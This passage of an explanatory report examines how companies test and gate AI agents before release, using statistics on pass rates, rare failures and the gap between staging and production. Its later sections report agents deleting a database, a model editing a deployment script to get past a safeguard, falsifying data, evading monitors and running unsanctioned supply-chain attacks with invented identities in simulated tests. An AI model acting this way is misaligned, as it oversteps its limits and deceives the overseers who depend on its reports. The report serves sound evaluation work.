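Maiorano has the most direct evidence, because he followed a gate through four weeks of development. Whenever a developer merged a change into the main code, an automated process tested the assistant on a set of questions in a staging environment. The gate returned "promote" if the assistant met all five thresholds, and "rollback" if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold (below 56% for cited sources). Otherwise it returned "hold", which sent the build to the engineers.

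The study covers 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases, during which the main question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions. The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rolled back two.

The two rollbacks came in the study's first two runs. In both, the assistant completed 100% of its tasks but cited a source in only 50% of the answers that needed one. By the third run, it cited a source in 100% of them. A gate based only on task completion and response times would have promoted both builds.

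This is a good argument for measuring more than task success, but weak evidence for the gate as a whole. Two consecutive runs with the same score on the same measure may well reflect one defect. None of the later runs missed a threshold, so the study can't show whether the other four thresholds would catch anything. Maiorano calls the two builds confirmed severe regressions, but he confirmed this by removing measures from the gate and seeing which builds then passed, which is not an independent check.

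He also reports that no promoted build later led to a rollback. But the assistant hadn't launched yet, so there were no customers to run into failures that the gate had missed. A separate review of 60 cases suggests that the gate did miss some. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts barely agreed with the gate's (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The model had only the text, so it couldn't detect slow responses or misrouted requests, but it found poor answers that the gate's checks had missed.

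Bousetouane tested his index on 12 configurations, which combined three models, two industries (finance and healthcare) and either weak or full instructions and controls. He scored each configuration on 25 test turns, then gave it a separate ten-turn exam with different traps. All three configurations rated "ready" passed the exam, all six rated "blocked" failed, and two of the three rated "ready with caveats" failed. An operator who deployed only the "ready" agents would have blocked one agent that passed the exam and deployed none that failed. Deploying the "ready with caveats" agents as well would have let through two that failed.

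The experiment doesn't show that hard blocks help, because all six blocked configurations already scored below 65 and the cap never changed a score. Bousetouane reports that the cap slightly improved the index's ranking of the configurations, from 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but his published scores can't produce that difference. The case for hard blocks relies on examples like the deleted database.

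Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks. When he compared testing methods, every model kept a pass rate of 100%, so there was no bad release to block. A method that compares patterns such as tool use and output length detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, but this doesn't show that the changes mattered, because the pass rate didn't fall. He is preparing experiments with deliberately introduced faults. The trials were also short, averaging about 100 to 560 tokens (words or parts of words) depending on the model, far fewer than an agent would need to repair a booking service.

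Tuan and Sanyal tested their method of writing scenarios but not the gate, which they describe as a proposed design. In their method, a language model writes the tests from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's rules, roles and terms. The tests covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, although the certificate is meant to require 95%. Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in the agents. The tests caught 40% of them in the main experiment, the lowest share of the four methods compared, and 51% and 56% when two other models wrote the scenarios. An agent could therefore have a high pass rate on tests like these and still have many undiscovered faults, though no agent in the pilot reached 95%.

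They do report that a simulation gate caught one real error, the name-handling error at the Vietnamese bank, but only after the agent on trial had missed the two sanctions matches. Tuan also founded the company whose platform uses the framework.

All four papers test a framework that their own authors designed, and none of them tests an agent that operates infrastructure.

### Where the block takes effect

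AWS puts the block in the deployment pipeline, the automated sequence that takes a change from a developer to production. The pipeline builds the agent, tests its behaviour, and scans it for excessive permissions and weaknesses that a planted instruction could exploit. If a score misses its threshold, the pipeline stops. An agent that passes starts with a canary release, and an alarm can restore the previous version within minutes. AWS advises teams to test this rollback by triggering it on purpose.

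Restoring the old agent doesn't bring back a database that the new one deleted, so the ticket company can't rely on a quick rollback to make up for a lenient gate when actions are irreversible. The guidance also recommends a pattern built around Amazon's own products, and it includes no data on how many bad releases the pattern has stopped.

A pipeline can only block agents that are deployed through it. Someone who deploys an agent by hand in the cloud console, or with a one-off script, skips every test. AWS lists both as practices to avoid. The ticket company could take deployment rights away from individual engineers, so that only the pipeline can put an agent into production.

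The pipeline's settings can also accidentally weaken the gate. Bhardwaj's software reports an inconclusive result with a separate code, which pipelines treat as a failure by default. A team can change this to a warning, but if the pipeline then continues, an agent that should have gone to a reviewer goes live without anyone deciding whether to deploy it.

A team can also shrink the test without changing the threshold. Two of Maiorano's diagnostic runs used only 13 questions and still received a "promote" under the same thresholds as the 133-question runs. A minimum coverage requirement, as in Bhardwaj's design, makes this harder to do by accident.

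Tuan and Sanyal would put the block in the runtime, the software that runs the agents. The runtime wouldn't start an agent in production without a valid certificate, and the agent's own code couldn't switch the check off. The check would also catch an agent that someone deployed by hand, if it ran on the same runtime. But an engineer who starts an agent on a laptop with a personal password would avoid it.

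Their runtime skips the check in staging and development, where people have to run uncertified agents to test them. The protection therefore depends on what the staging environment can reach. If someone at the ticket company gives the staging agent a password for the live database, perhaps to copy realistic data, an untested agent has access to production and the runtime does not flag it.

A company can also leave the decision to a committee that reads the test report and signs a release. Bousetouane designed his bands and reports partly for such reviews. People can weigh things that a score leaves out, such as whether a reported deletion was really a fault in the test equipment. But requiring a signature doesn't by itself stop an engineer from deploying before the committee meets, or a team from releasing a newer version than the one approved. The pipeline or runtime can help prevent this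 by checking for a signature that matches the exact version being deployed.

Exceptions create a similar problem. Suppose the head of operations lets a blocked agent work over one holiday weekend because no staff are available. If the exception has no end date in the system, the agent may still be on call months later.

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Bhardwaj defines an agent as a prompt, tools, a model and the logic that controls its steps, and his tests are meant to check changes to any of these. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate becomes invalid when the code, the model version or the ontology changes. It also expires after a maximum age, which they don't specify.

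Changing an agent's instructions, tools and controls can affect its failure rate much more than changing its model, so a company that retests only when the model changes could miss the larger effect. Bousetouane also analysed 10,000 test turns. With weak instructions, tool descriptions and controls, his strongest model failed in 49.0% of turns and his mid-sized model in 49.8%. With fuller ones, the strongest model failed in 0.8%. The turns were designed to provoke failures. The fuller setup also changed several things at once, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a prompt.

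Changes to an agent's permissions are easy to overlook. Suppose the ticket agent's database account gains the right to delete tables. The prompt, the list of tools, the model and the code all stay the same, so a system that monitors only these won't trigger a retest. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate includes the actions that the agent may take, so it would no longer be accurate, but detecting this requires comparing it with the account's actual rights. The simplest solution is for the company to retest the agent whenever it gains a permission. Removing a permission can matter too, since agents in OpenAI's tests sometimes looked for a way around an "access denied" error.

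An agent's performance can change when the model provider updates the model, even if the company using the agent changes nothing. Bhardwaj describes an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right department on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model without announcing it. The company's own files haven't changed, so its test pipeline never starts. The company can guard against this by using a fixed model version, if the provider offers one, and by running the tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes.

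Cost limits how often a company can run these tests. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Maiorano's much lighter test took a median of just under seven minutes, which made it practical to run after every merge.

Bhardwaj suggests checks that need fewer runs for routine changes and a full set of runs before a release. One of his methods needs no new runs because it analyses records of earlier ones, but it can't show whether a new version has got worse, since that version has no earlier runs. The ticket company might use a short test when it rewords the agent's incident summaries, and repeat the full stress test when it gives the agent a new model, tool or permission.

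A blocked agent also needs a new test once the team has fixed it. Maiorano turns failures that the gate finds into new test questions, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed. The ticket company should likewise add the deleted-database incident to its test, along with incidents the developers haven't seen. Otherwise the team might fix the problem with an instruction that protects only that database.

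## What does a pass threshold say about risk in production?

Suppose the ticket company's gate requires 95%, and the agent handles 190 of 200 staged incidents correctly. It just passes. If the company ran the same test on the same agent again, it would probably get a slightly different count, and the agent would fail if that count were 187.

### A pass rate is an estimate

The simplest model treats each run as the toss of a biased coin. The agent succeeds with a fixed probability *p*, and no run affects another. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is then:

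[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Nobody knows *p*. The test gives an estimate of it, p̂ = k/n, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, whose two ends are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), 190 successes in 200 runs give an interval of 91.0% to 97.3% for the success rate. So the agent may fail as many as one incident in 11 or as few as one in 37.

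The same model gives the chance of a false pass. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 93%, two points below what the company wants. It still passes if it fails no more than 10 of the 200 runs. The probability of that is 16.6%, or about one in six.

| True success rate | Chance of at least 190 successes in 200 runs | Chance of managing this at least once in three tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
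| 93% | 17% | 42% |
| 95% | 58% | 93% |
| 97% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The gate also blocks many agents that it should pass. An agent with exactly the 95% success rate the company asked for fails the test 42% of the time.

Bhardwaj's rule, which requires the whole interval to be at or above the threshold, nearly eliminates false passes. An agent needs 197 successes in 200 runs to pass, and one with a true rate of 93% reaches that number about once in 2,900 tests. But an agent with a true rate of 97% passes only 15% of the time, and nearly all its other results are inconclusive. To reduce both problems, the company needs more runs, and halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many.

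These figures are optimistic if the company repeats a few scenarios many times. An agent that misreads a scenario once will probably misread it again, so twenty scenarios with ten runs each provide less information than 200 independent runs. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario and *m* is the number of runs per scenario, the n runs are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 36, and the interval widens to 83–99%.

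Fu and colleagues had this problem with 3,000 trials on only 20 tasks. To account for the repetition, they calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single trials.

### Trying again until the agent passes

A team whose agent narrowly fails will be tempted to rerun the test, perhaps because one of the failures looked like bad luck. If the agent with a true rate of 93% gets three independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.166)³, or 42%. Even a company that doesn't intend to cheat gets these better odds if it counts only the pass and ignores the failed attempts.

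The company can prevent this by counting every run. If it pools the three tests and requires 570 successes in 600 runs, the same agent passes only about 3% of the time. Pooling makes sense only if the agent stayed the same throughout.

Testing more scenarios can also increase false blocks. If failing any one of 50 scenarios blocks a release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good agent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Bhardwaj uses a standard remedy, the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which ranks the scenarios by the strength of the evidence against the agent. The strongest result has to be significant at 5%/50, the next at 5%/49, and so on. This limits the chance of any false block to 5%, but the company then needs more runs to catch a scenario in which the agent really does perform poorly.

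### What a clean record rules out

For a hard block, such as a deleted database, the best possible result is zero. If the agent deletes a database with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

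After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. If the ticket agent carries out 1,000 tasks a month, a 1% rate would mean an average of 10 deletions a month, and the test hasn't ruled that out. The true figure may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it.

To rule out a deletion rate above 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 runs without a deletion. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 per run, they would cost $150,000 to $450,000. A single deletion would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 runs in total to make the same claim.

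The rule of three gives a worst case. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, answer a question that an operator may find more useful: how long is a system with a clean record likely to keep it? They start from complete ignorance about the failure rate and update on the test. After a time t₀ without a failure, the probability of surviving a further time *t* is:

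t₀ / (t₀ + t)

There is therefore an even chance that the system will last as long again as it already has. Counting tasks instead of hours gives these figures for the ticket agent:

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the deletion rate | Average deletions per 1,000 tasks at that bound | Chance of no deletion in the first 1,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 75% |
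| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 97% |

The last column assumes that the company has no evidence about the agent's reliability beyond the 300 runs. On that assumption, it should expect a deletion in the first month. A company with good independent reasons to trust the agent would expect a better than 23% chance of avoiding one.

### Zero flags in 54,218 tasks

When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work with GPT-6 Astra, a judge graded misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning that the behaviour was part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports no level 4 flags in 54,218 tasks. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags is below about 1 in 18,000, so a million similar tasks a month could still produce up to about 55.

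Even this bound assumes, among other things, that the simulated tasks resemble the real ones. OpenAI says the results are more useful as a signal about internal use than as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. The simulation also kept the earlier conversation fixed and generated only the last turn of each task, so the bound applies to single turns, and an agent working through a long incident may take many turns.

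The judge must also detect level 4 behaviour. If it detects only half of the cases, the bound on the true rate doubles to 1 in 9,000. This is a concern with Astra, which sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls it a "scary combination" when a model misbehaves less often but gets better at hiding it.

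Finally, Astra has to behave in the simulation as it would in real work. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, against an expected 50% for a perfect simulation.

Another result for Astra shows that a clean record may reveal little about behaviour under slightly different conditions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on its falsification rate at 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. That rate is 11 times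 the bound, which applied only to runs with the explanation.

The simulation produced enough level 3 flags to estimate a rate. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 of these flags, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, Astra's true rate is between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 1,100, and the true reduction from Sol is between about 30% and 69%. So Astra very probably does better than Sol on these tasks.

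In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy.

### Why the failure rate isn't the whole risk

One failure can cost thousands of times as much as another, so a company also needs to estimate its expected loss by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and adding the results.

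Suppose one version of the ticket agent fails in 5% of incidents, and each failure costs $200 in engineers' time. Its expected loss is $10 per incident. A second version fails this way in only 1% of incidents, but once in 2,000 incidents it deletes the customer database, at a cost of $1 million. Its expected loss is $2 + $500 = $502 per incident. In a test of 200 runs, the second version has a 90% chance of not deleting the database, so it would probably look like the better agent.

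The company can also work backwards from a loss to a threshold. If it will accept an average loss of $1,000 a month from deletions, and the agent does 1,000 tasks a month, the deletion rate must be no more than one in a million. Showing that would take 3 million runs without a deletion. But if tested backups reduce the cost of a deletion to $10,000, the acceptable rate rises to 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 runs are enough. Backups may well be a cheaper way to meet the same limit than the extra test runs.

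One loss of $1 million adds as much to expected loss as a thousand losses of $1,000, but a small company might not survive losing $1 million at once. Irreversible failures are also harder to measure. The company can find out how often the agent restarts services needlessly by letting it work and counting, but it can't sensibly do the same with irreversible deletions.

Identical agents can also fail together. Suppose 500 companies use copies of the same agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of causing an outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, about five companies have one each month. If they all come from a shared flaw, such as a log format that the model misreads, the average is still five a month, but all 500 companies may go down in one month out of 100, with no outages in the other 99. Vendor support staff who could handle five outages a month could not handle that many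 at once.

Suppose a company uses a second agent to check the first. If each agent misses 10% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, both miss the same command 1% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini explain why programs written by separate teams fail together more often than this calculation suggests. Some inputs are harder than others, and a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard for the other too. For example, if one dangerous command in five is difficult, each agent independently misses half of those, and neither misses an easy one, then each agent still misses 10% of dangerous commands, but both miss the same command 5% of the time. Two agents built on the same model would probably miss more of the same commands.

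An agent with a high average pass rate can also be unlikely to succeed every time. If an agent resists 99% of hostile instructions and an attacker can plant 100 of them in its logs, the chance that it resists them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the agent instead always falls for the same 1% of instructions, an attacker who finds one of them will succeed every time.

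OpenAI reports how well Astra resists both single and repeated attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, which hid instructions in material from other sources, Astra resisted 99.79% of single attacks. In a separate test with the security company Gray Swan, attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, and their estimated chance of succeeding at least once was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two figures can't be converted into each other because the tests used different attacks. The second measure is closer to the risk for an agent that reads log files outsiders can write to, since an attacker can keep trying.

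### How far testing can go

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure must not exceed one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met this target, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

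Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli considered a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed its first six bugs. They assumed that each fix would keep reducing the rate by the same proportion. On that assumption, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

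Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. At its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and by the 130th it was 70 times. They also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault. If the ticket agent deletes a database on its 20,000th run and the team rewrites its instructions, the 19,999 clean runs were all done with the old version.

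In the same paper, Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to find bugs, not to measure dependability. An engineer can load a bridge with twice its normal traffic and conclude that it has a safety margin, because a bridge that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one. The same reasoning fails for software, because a particular combination of events can break it at any load. The ticket agent could survive a full disk and a misleading log together and still fail on a quiet night when a customer has an unusual name.

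The required testing is less daunting for an agent than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time, and the ticket agent gets only 1,000 tasks a month. If the company wants at most a 1% chance of a deletion in any month, the rate per task must be below about 1 in 100,000, and showing that takes 300,000 clean runs. If each run takes half an hour, as in *SREGym*, 100 test systems working in parallel would need about two months. At Bhardwaj's prices, the runs would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million, which a large AI lab could afford but the ticket company almost certainly couldn't.

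Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They reject the fixed limits that other authors attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. What testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. They also write that faster computers have made very large simulated tests possible, which makes other doubts more important, especially doubts about whether the test equipment and the method of judging results are sound.

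Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Getting more from fewer runs

The ticket company can do fewer runs if it already has some evidence, such as good behavior by the lab's earlier models or the agent's long record at another company. Bhardwaj's statistical method allows for this by combining an agent's history with its new results.

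A record of good models says less about the next one than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models, the chance that the next one is good is 11/12, or 92%. This assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful when each has new abilities. Littlewood and Strigini also show that an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million must have more or less believed this before the test.

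Sequential tests save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each run, the tester compares how well the record so far fits a good agent and a bad one. In Bhardwaj's example, which separates a 90% success rate from an 80% one, a fixed test needs 109 runs. His formulas for the sequential version give an average of about 54, whichever kind of agent it is. (He states 34 for the bad agent, which his formula doesn't produce.)

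When failures are rare, a sequential test mostly saves time on bad agents. Two deletions in the first few runs would be enough to reject the ticket agent. Accepting it would take about 3,300 clean runs if the test is designed to distinguish a deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, with a 5% chance of each type of error. Those runs would rule out only the higher rate, and ruling out every rate above 1 in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 clean runs.

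Importance sampling can reduce the number of test runs much further. The tester runs rare, dangerous conditions much more often than they occur in production, then weights the results by how common those conditions are there. Suppose the ticket agent would delete a database only when a disk is full and the latest backup is missing, and that these conditions occur together in one incident in 1,000. Then 300 runs under those conditions without a deletion would put the deletion rate below 1% in such incidents and below 1 in 100,000 overall. It would take 300,000 ordinary runs without a deletion to show the same overall rate.

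This is the best statistical argument for stress tests, but it requires the company to know which conditions are dangerous and how often they occur. If the agent also deletes databases in a situation nobody thought of, the 300 runs don't measure that risk. Qi and colleagues list verification for rare events among the open problems for AI agents.

The company can also combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument made up of a claim, such as "the agent will not destroy bookings", and the evidence and assumptions behind it. Suppose the company is 99% sure that the agent's database account cannot delete tables, and 300 clean runs have put the deletion rate below 1% for an agent whose account can. Multiplying the 1% doubt by the 1% rate gives a risk below 1 in 10,000. The runs have to use an account that can delete tables, because otherwise they would test the permission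 rather than the agent.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish evidence that a failure is impossible from evidence that it is rare. A permission check provides the first kind, which can support a strong claim with little effort if the mechanism is simple enough to inspect. An access rule for a database account is much simpler than a language model.

The same multiplication can also raise the estimated risk. If there is a 1% chance that the test software fails to record deletions, the agent's true deletion rate could be 1% even after a million runs with none recorded. That possibility alone adds 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to the estimated risk, and more runs won't reduce it. The company would do better to delete a test database on purpose and check that the software records the deletion.

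Safety arguments also have a weakness, because people tend to combine the evidence informally. Littlewood and Strigini found most such combinations unconvincing in 1993, and in 2011 they complained that engineers still had little data on how well recommended practices work. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

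### An absolute standard, the last version, or a human

So far the threshold has been an absolute number. A company can derive only this kind of threshold from the loss it is willing to accept, so it suits irreversible failures. Its drawback is that testing takes many runs when the acceptable failure rate is low.

"No worse than the last version" is easier to use for updates, since the company already has a baseline and doesn't have to decide how safe is safe enough. It doesn't always take fewer runs to test, because both versions' success rates are uncertain. By Bhardwaj's formula, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, it takes 150 runs of each version to detect a fall from 95% to 85%, and about 2,400 of each to detect a fall from 95% to 93%.

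A test with too few runs will usually find no significant difference, and a careless team may take this as proof that the new version is just as good. Bhardwaj guards against this mistake by requiring enough runs to detect a drop of the chosen size, and treats the result as inconclusive if there are fewer.

Small declines can still add up. With Bhardwaj's margin set at ten points, as in his example, an agent that starts at 95% and loses five points in each of five updates would fall to 70% without triggering a block. The company can prevent this by comparing every update with one fixed version as well as with the previous one.

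Requiring an agent to be "no worse than a human operator" is attractive because a human would otherwise do the job. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning for robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. For infrastructure, Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a database repair test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios. The best automated system safely repaired 17.9%, so the human standard would have blocked every system in the test.

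For rare disasters, the human rate is uncertain too. Suppose the ticket company's engineers have handled 12,000 incidents and deleted one database. Their true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 470,000. An agent would need about 6,000 clean runs to match the higher rate and 1.4 million to match the lower one.

A human standard must also account for the number of tasks. If the agent fails as often per task as an engineer but does ten times as many tasks, perhaps because it responds to minor alerts that people used to ignore, the company will have ten times as many accidents. To keep the number of accidents the same, the agent's failure rate would have to be a tenth of the engineer's.

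## Why can an agent pass its tests and still fail in production?

The calculations so far assume that the test resembles the agent's real work. If it doesn't, more runs only measure the wrong behaviour more precisely. A test is valid for a deployment decision to the extent that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour on the live system.

An agent's failure rate in production is an average over the situations it meets there:

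failure rate = Σ w(s) × r(s)

Here w(s) is the share of tasks that involve situation *s*, and r(s) is how often the agent fails in that situation. A test can mislead because it contains a different mix of situations than production does, or because the agent behaves differently in the test's copy of a situation than in the real one.

The mix of incidents alone can make an agent's violation rate much higher in production than in testing. Suppose the ticket agent commits a scope violation in 10% of incidents with ambiguous instructions and in 0.1% of all others. If 2% of the staged incidents have ambiguous instructions, the violation rate in the test is 0.3%. If 20% of real incidents do, the rate in production is 2.1%, seven times as high.

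### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra left the decoy flags alone and never tried to get past a formal refusal. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the model before its public release and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside its task.

AISI based its test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. This let Astra try a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that others use. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra wrote malicious contributions to code outside its task and invented identities to deceive developers. It harmed no real project, because other language models simulated the response to every command.

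AISI ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, according to its technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so it could see the full range of Astra's behaviour. It says those safeguards would probably have stopped much of that behaviour.

Published sources give different figures for Astra's supply chain attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings, says Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's system card gives a figure of 12.0% (60 of 499 runs) for instructions that didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI edited the instructions to put the internet out of bounds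 more explicitly, the behaviour appeared in 0.4% of runs (2 of 500).

Both figures count runs, not separate challenges. They come from different sets of runs, because no whole number out of 499 rounds to 29.2%. The system card appeared on 3 September, while AISI was still doing follow-up experiments. AISI published its results on 28 September. It ran some scenarios with a summary of the agent's earlier work and others without one, so a different mix of scenarios may explain the difference between the two figures.

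| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's test, as reported by Help Net Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | The hardest problems in ExploitGym | Difficult simulated hacking exercises |
| Forbidden shortcut | A second flag in the test equipment | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Safeguards against hacking | Off | Off |
| What the figures count | Substantial attacks on the decoy | Completed supply-chain attacks |
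| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The safeguards were off in both tests, so they can't explain the contrast. OpenAI designed the decoy test around an unwritten limit and Astra respected it, so Astra doesn't simply ignore limits that aren't written down. One possible reason for the contrast is that OpenAI's training penalises cheating across many tasks, and taking a flag from the test equipment looks a lot like cheating. Contributing code to a public project is normal work for a coding agent, so the boundary may be less obvious there.

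Sol's lower rate in the supply-chain test may also partly reflect a lack of skill, since AISI's figure counts completed attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every run of another AISI exercise, which Astra solved in every completed run. However, AISI also found more unsanctioned activity from Astra in general.

According to AISI, the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have noticed the simulation. Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the imitation. If it attacks only when it has identified the target as fake, the results reveal much less about real deployments. But OpenAI's system card mentions earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated, and then acted outside their task. An agent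 that behaves less safely when it suspects a test is therefore still dangerous in production, because it can mistake a real system for a simulated one.

Both sets of results can be true because they measure r(s) in different situations. Neither measures w(s), the share of real tasks that would put Astra in such a situation. So an operator can't use either OpenAI's zero or AISI's 29.2% as a general rate of scope violations.

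The results suggest some conditions for an operator to test. One is the wording of the agent's scope, since a more explicit limit reduced the attacks by a factor of 30. Another is a request for permission that no person answers. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The ticket company could check whether its agent treats an automatic "request received" at 3 a.m. as permission to change the database.

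### What staging leaves out

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much an imperfect copy of production reduces a forecast's accuracy. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. After the new model's release, they compared how often it misbehaved in the test and in real conversations. OpenAI used the same approach to simulate Astra's coding work.

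The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The model would have passed a deployment test that allowed up to 10 cases per 100,000.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again in the test set-up. Because the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the set-up. This mismatch was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the production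 software, which they have since fixed.

A chat service is much easier to copy than a company's infrastructure. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, screens customer service agents before live trials. In staging, the agent sees the same tool descriptions as in production, but any tool that holds or changes data returns an invented response in the right format. The screen caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but it can't show what a real tool would have done. If the ticket company used the same approach, the simulated restart tool might always report success, even though the real service sometimes can't reach its database after a restart.

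Help Net Security reports that AISI itself disclosed similar differences for the exercise that Astra solved and Sol didn't, a simulated company network. The network had no real users, no cloud login services and no security staff responding to the attack. The testers had also turned off a Windows protection because it didn't work well inside their virtual machines, and a router configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. The exercise tests attacks rather than repairs, but a staging environment for the ticket agent could easily have the same kinds of gaps, and an accidental shortcut there could let the agent pass when it shouldn't.

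### Long tasks and accumulated state

Most of the tests described so far end within an hour. In the simulated network, Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, and the median for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 15.4 hours. A half-hour trial can't show how such an agent behaves on the second day of a run.

An agent can pass its tests and still fail in production partly because production jobs can be longer, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its scope at each step, it will do so at least once in about 4% of 40-step trials and about 63% of 1,000-step jobs. These figures assume that the steps are independent, but in practice each step depends on what the agent did and learned earlier.

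An agent can also lose instructions during a long task. When the record of its work becomes too long for the model to process at once, the surrounding software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. A summary of the ticket agent's night might keep the goal of restoring bookings but omit the instruction to leave payroll alone.

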